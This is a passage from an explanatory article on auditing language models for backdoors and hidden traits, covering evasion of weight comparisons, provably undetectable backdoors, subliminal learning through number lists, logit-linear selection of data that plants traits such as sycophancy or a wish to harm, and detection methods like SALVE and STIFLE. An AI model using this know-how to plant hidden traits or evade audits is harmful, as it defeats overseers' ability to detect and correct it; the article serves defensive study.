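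Controls of this kind are useful for judging methods, but not for auditing an unknown model. To build one, an auditor would need the suspect model's training prompts, including the trigger, and would already know most of what the audit was meant to find. An outsider can at most fine-tune the base model on plausible normal data and see which words come up even without the backdoor training.

### Diluted backdoors and innocent specialists

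In all five backdoors, the poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. An attacker might plant a far smaller share in a large and otherwise useful dataset. The largest parts of the weight difference would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor might not appear among the four singular vectors that the test keeps from each matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this. The ordinary chat models in *Watch the Weights* suggest that such a backdoor could be hard to detect, since about half of OLMo's 1,000 directions had descriptions containing the word "multilingual".

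The controls were trained on the same prompts as the backdoored models, but they also don't include a model that learned to talk about the hidden subject for a legitimate reason. A marine museum's assistant, for example, would probably also have "whale" at the top of its list. An auditor could not use the comparison to distinguish this assistant from a model that brings up whales on a secret signal, and would have to find out when the model uses the word.

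The tests also cover only one model, so it is unknown whether the J++-lens would do as well on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Deliberate evasion and undetectable backdoors

A backdoor can be designed to evade a particular comparison, and none of the methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested worked against every variant they tried. This is a good reason to compare weights as well as activations or outputs, and to treat a negative result as weak evidence that a model is clean.

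Better methods may catch some of these variants, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical method can catch every backdoor. Their proofs cover classifiers, such as the bank's loan model, and rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

Their first result applies to any classifier. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor such that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions give different outputs. This holds even if the auditor can query both versions freely. Comparing a suspect model's outputs with those of a perfect reference can therefore fail completely, however many inputs the auditor tries. The result does not guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from someone who examines the weights.

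The second result applies only to certain simple networks with one hidden layer. For these, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and the training data. Nobody has proved the same for a large language model whose clean base is public. An auditor of such a model also has more information, because subtracting the base model's weights shows exactly which weights changed, though not what the changes are for.

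Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that users should look for ways to make backdoors harmless without having to detect them. Users could require proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure, including its random choices. They could also alter the inputs slightly before the model reads them, which disrupts some triggers but makes the model less accurate. CleanGen serves the same purpose by replacing suspicious tokens without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor, but it comes with no such proof.

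## Hidden traits in training data that never mentions them

The comparisons that found "cake" and "whale" worked because the fine-tuned models had trained on texts about those subjects. But a model can also acquire a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect called *subliminal learning*. One of the models whose activations Minder and colleagues examined had learned to favour cats by training on lists of numbers.

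Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it to love owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, this copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, against 12% for copies trained on lists from a neutral model. The same process also passed on harmful traits.

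The copies in the 12% group are control fine-tunes, so neither the format of the lists nor the fine-tuning itself explains the preference for owls.

Most later studies use a version of this recipe, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out for open models:

1. Give a *teacher* model a system prompt with the trait, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
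2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a *student* model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the trait prompt.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

### The role of a shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough training step on anything the teacher produced can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. This holds whatever the training texts are about.

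The effect is clearest in a small image network. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) repeats an experiment in which a teacher network learns to recognise digits and has a few spare outputs that play no part in its training. A student with the same random starting weights then trains only to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. The student still learns to recognise digits well above chance, without training on any pictures of them.

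The theorem doesn't predict how much of a trait will transfer, and transfer doesn't strictly require a shared starting point. Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer between models with different bases. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), preferences passed between small Pythia models that had different starting weights, different data orders or both, and between models of different sizes. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment towards New York City or Ronald Reagan can pass between model families through normal-looking text. An auditor therefore can't rule out hidden traits in a dataset just because an unrelated model wrote it.

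Transfer can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the added LoRA matrices and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named the wolf 50% of the time under the system prompt it was trained with but only 13% of the time with no system prompt, so an auditor who tested it without the prompt could have missed the preference.

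### Why reading the data fails

The trait doesn't depend on the words a reader would look for, so filtering them out doesn't remove it. Madl trained students to match a teacher's next-token probabilities but left the name of one company or product out of the training targets. In later tests, the students still gave that name an average probability of 0.40, about 2,500 times the original value. The name's output weights resemble those of related words, so training on those words raised its probability too.

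People also find it hard to predict the effects of data that looks ordinary. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to build thousands of small datasets that change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. For a sample of 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model reached 86%, so reading the data can help predict its side effects. But these trials offered a short list of possible effects to choose from, which a real auditor doesn't have.

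In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found nothing when they used keyword searches and GPT-4o to check data that shifts a model's preferences towards pandas, New York City, Reagan or the UK. They instead ran the data through the untrained model, averaged its activations, and added this average to the model's activations while it answered questions about its favourites. For pandas, this predicted a rise from 13% to 26%, and training produced 30%. For Reagan, it predicted 22%, but training produced 98%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 76% to 83%, but training reduced the preference to 3%. They also chose the strength of the added activations that gave the best result, which an auditor couldn't do before training.

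A more direct comparison uses the probability of the data. If a prompt about owls changed which numbers the teacher wrote, those numbers should be slightly more probable with that prompt than without it. The reference can then be the same model with another prompt, so both have the same weights and training. This tests which prompt best explains a text, rather than what a model learned.

### The score behind logit-linear selection

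*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to select existing data that will give a model a chosen trait. It uses preference data, in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. Training on such data makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

For a question $q$, a preferred answer $r^+$, a rejected answer $r^-$ and a trait prompt $s$, the score is

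$$w = \left[\log p(r^+ \mid q, s) - \log p(r^- \mid q, s)\right] - \left[\log p(r^+ \mid q) - \log p(r^- \mid q)\right]$$

It measures how much the trait prompt raises the model's preference for one answer over the other. Suppose someone asks how to wash a wool jumper, and neither answer mentions an animal. With invented log-likelihoods, the calculation is:

| | With "You love owls" | Without it | Change |
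|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −41.0 | −41.6 | +0.6 |
| Rejected answer | −44.2 | −44.1 | −0.1 |
| Preferred minus rejected | 3.2 | 2.5 | +0.7 |

The score of 0.7 means that the owl prompt doubled the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. The preferred answer was already more likely than the rejected one without the prompt, but the subtraction removes this existing difference, just as a reference model removes the effect of an example's difficulty in a membership test.

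*Logit-linear selection* computes the score for every pair in a large dataset and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The reasoning is that the log-probability of an answer behaves roughly like a product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the question and answer:

$$\log p(r \mid q, s) \approx \langle \psi(q, r), \phi(s) \rangle$$

Almost every example then points slightly towards or away from any given trait. One example has little effect, but thousands that point slightly towards the trait can together clearly change the model. In one demonstration by Aden-Ali and colleagues, a model trained on selected data answered in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture about this work, add that the researchers also removed examples directly related to the target behaviour.

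An auditor who suspects a particular trait can also use the score to test for it, by comparing the average score on the suspect data with the average on ordinary preference data. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the suspect data averages 0.1 higher. That difference would be undetectable in a single pair, but over 10,000 pairs the average would be ten standard errors above the ordinary average.

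If the trait is unknown, the auditor has no $s$ to put into the formula. The auditor could try thousands of possible prompts, but one would always score highest, often for an innocent reason. Data from a polite customer-service team, for example, would score highly for "You are polite". An auditor can therefore use the formula only to test a trait they already suspect, and Aden-Ali and colleagues left detection as an open problem. Three studies from autumn 2026 addressed it.

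### A base model with two descriptions of the assistant

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, scores the text with a base model that has had no chat training. The auditor writes a short header for each hypothesis, such as a statement that the assistant in the following dialogue loves owls. For an answer $x$ to a question $q$, the score is

$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid \text{header A}, q) - \log P(x \mid \text{header B}, q)$$

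The auditor adds up the scores of several answers, and a high total favours header A. Amram calls this *persona-header likelihood evaluation*. It needs no training and no labelled examples.

To test it, Amram had the chat version of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, write number lists and short answers to moral dilemmas under different system prompts. One prompt gave the model a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully because there was no opportunity. Filters removed answers that mentioned the trait or seemed unusual. For comparison, Amram showed the same chat model and GPT-4.1 the two candidate prompts and asked which had produced each text. These are the AUCs with 30 texts at a time:

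| Prompts to tell apart | Base model with headers | Olmo asked directly | GPT-4.1 asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains, number lists | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles, number lists | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Owls or no prompt, number lists | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Secret harm or no prompt, answers | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

A single number list gave an AUC of only 0.62 for owls against trains. If the lists provide independent evidence and their scores follow bell curves, 30 of them should give an AUC of about 0.95, close to the measured 0.96. The low figures for the direct questions can still reflect information in those models. An AUC of 0.02 is a nearly perfect ranking in the wrong direction, but an auditor without labelled examples wouldn't know to reverse it.

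The auditor still has to come up with the candidate prompts. In Amram's test, given 30 answers and six possible prompts, the base model picked the right prompt 56% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. Amram had to leave out a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model gave it the highest likelihood for any chat model's answers.

### What the headers pick up

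Some of these results probably reflect style more than the trait. The model with the owl prompt used the word "I" in 56% of its answers to the dilemmas, compared with 4% without a prompt. Headers about eagles or trains separated these two groups of answers about as well as the owl header did. When Amram also told the models not to mention their animal, the base model could no longer distinguish owl answers from eagle answers, although it still could with number lists.

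The result for secret harm also calls for caution. A vague header stating that the assistant had a hidden intention, but no opportunity to act on it, separated the secret-harm answers from those without a prompt with an AUC of 0.95. But the same header perfectly separated the owl answers from those without a prompt, even though the owl prompt contains no hidden intention. Amram concludes that the header mostly detects the presence of some system prompt. Comparing secret harm with a secret wish to be the user's closest friend is a better test, because the two prompts have nearly the same wording. In that comparison, the AUC was 0.88 on written answers but 0.52 on number lists.

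The method also did not detect harmful behaviour, because the model with the secret-harm prompt gave no more harmful answers than the one without it, even in tests that gave it an opportunity to do harm. All the traits came from system prompts, and a trait trained into the weights might leave different traces. Amram also found that the scores overstate the evidence. An auditor can correct them by sampling the audited model under each hypothesis, but a correction derived from a different model doesn't work.

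### Searching for the prompt with SALVE

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, remove the need for a list of candidates. They keep the model's weights fixed and look for the system prompt $s$ that makes the whole dataset most probable, by minimising

$$\text{average of } -\log p(y \mid q, s)$$

over its questions $q$ and answers $y$. If the same model wrote the answers under some prompt, no other prompt can do better on average, given enough unfiltered data. The average loss equals a fixed amount plus the KL divergence between the writer's probabilities and those under $s$, which is zero when the two prompts are the same.

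Nobody can try every possible text, so their method, SALVE, searches in stages:

1. Replace the system prompt with 128 vectors that need not correspond to any words, and adjust them to lower the loss on the data.
2. Ask the model, with these vectors in place, to repeat its system prompt.
3. Build the reply one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, sample 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, test each as a real system prompt on 256 examples, and keep the four with the lowest loss.
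4. Return the draft with the lowest loss of all.

Hu and colleagues ran this five times on each of four sets of number lists, generated by teacher models instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Eighteen of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal, compared with 17 for an earlier method that also has the model put its vectors into words. Seven other search methods, including one that used a language model to propose prompts, never produced a prompt naming the right animal. Some of them found prompts with fairly low loss, but those prompts were gibberish.

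The differences in loss are small. The loss was 0.516 under Qwen's default prompt, 0.437 under SALVE's prompts and 0.410 under the teacher's real prompt, so SALVE closed about three quarters of the gap between the default prompt and the real one.

It also named the animal in data that had barely changed the student, including data from Llama models. So finding a trait in the data doesn't prove that a model trained on that data has it. When Hu and colleagues changed the training, for example by adding 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, the Llama students did acquire the preference. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that the data is harmless, because another developer's training recipe might pass on the trait.

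The most useful test for auditors used real preference data. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs by logit-linear selection, once for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and once for a wish to harm people. They ran SALVE three times on each set with each of five models, four of which were not used in the selection. A language model then read each recovered prompt and predicted five changes in behaviour, and another checked whether any prediction matched the trait.

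For almost every model, at least one of the three runs produced a prompt that revealed the trait. On randomly sampled pairs from the same collection, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts, and the predictions hardly ever matched. SALVE is therefore unlikely to report sycophancy or malice when neither is present.

However, a random sample has the same mix of styles as the full collection, so the check doesn't show what SALVE would return for innocent data from one unusual source, such as a single company's support desk. SALVE would presumably describe that company's style, and the auditor would have to decide whether the description was suspicious. The recovered prompts can also contain invented details, such as a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs" in a prompt recovered for sycophancy.

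### Comparing updates from many datasets

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for an unknown trait in the weights instead of the text. They have one suspect teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks, then they fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset. Subtracting the base model's weights from each copy's weights gives one update per task. A trait that the teacher puts into every dataset should appear in all the updates to a similar degree, while the skills for each task should vary.

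Suppose that each update has only two parts, with these invented sizes:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 0.56 |

The average update consists mostly of skill. Dividing by the variance reverses this, because the trait is small but consistent. With many dimensions, Egan and colleagues do the same with a matrix $S$ that records how the updates vary together:

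$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\,\bar\Delta$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average update and $\hat u$ is the estimated direction of the trait. They call the method STIFLE.

They tested it on a Qwen model with ten tasks, including number lists, lists of names or minerals, code and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine. In the tasks where they also measured performance, removing the right amount of this direction eliminated the animal preference without harming performance. Amplifying it strongly made the model mention the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so an auditor could discover the trait without guessing it first.

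The formula returns a direction whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening tool whose output someone has to interpret. A teacher's usual tone or sentence length could be just as consistent across tasks as a love of owls. Running the same procedure on a clean teacher would show which directions appear without a hidden trait. The auditor also needs several datasets from the same teacher. A trait that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a backdoor, may not affect all of them equally.

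Some training includes no text from a teacher model to examine. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The students trained only on their own outputs and these scores. Their preferences still shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable experiments, though usually only slightly.

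The reference for each run was a second run whose judge favoured a different animal. Comparing each run with the starting model would have been misleading, because the changes common to both runs were 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the trait's effect.

### Signals that weaken across model families

An outsider often doesn't know which model wrote a dataset, or can't run that model. In Amram's test with secret harm, using Olmo's base model as the reference gave an AUC of 0.94 on Olmo's answers, and using Qwen's base model gave 0.82. Qwen's chat model reached only 0.61, even with the exact system prompts. Chat training probably differs more between developers than pretraining does, so an unrelated base model may be a better reference than an unrelated chat model.

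*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why part of the signal survives. A teacher's system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to its activations, with some effects common to different models and others specific to one. An unrelated reference can detect only the common part. Kim and Choi likewise detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family than the student. A negative result from an unrelated reference is therefore weak evidence about how the data would affect a close relative of the model that generated it.

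### Numerical precision

Companies often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which is called *quantization*. An auditor may test the 16-bit version while users receive a 4-bit one. In November 2026, Masud and Shefa showed in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* that this difference in precision can change the result of an audit.

They trained two Qwen students on number lists from a teacher told to love pandas, and two control students on lists from a neutral teacher. Two more students trained on ordinary text that mentioned pandas, which Masud and Shefa stopped when the preference was about as strong. They then rounded all the models with two common methods, HQQ and NF4. The table gives the average probability of answering "panda":

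| Version | Neutral controls | Trained on panda teacher's numbers | Trained on text about pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17% | 54% | 51% |
| 8-bit, HQQ | 17% | 57% | 52% |
| 4-bit, HQQ | 17% | 64% | 51% |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 18% | 29% | 52% |

Of two methods for rounding the weights to 4 bits, one strengthened the hidden preference and the other removed most of it, although their rounding errors were almost equally large. The effect depended on which weights the errors fell on. When Masud and Shefa shuffled one method's errors among neighbouring weights, the students' lead over the controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its 16-bit value. Both methods preserved more than 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning, so comparing weights could give the same result for models that behaved very differently.

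The evidence covers one model, one animal and two training runs of each kind. But the preference that came from openly worded text stayed stable, so rounding doesn't disturb every fine-tuned behaviour equally. An auditor should test the version that users will receive and round the reference model in the same way. Otherwise, the difference between the two models also includes the effect of rounding.
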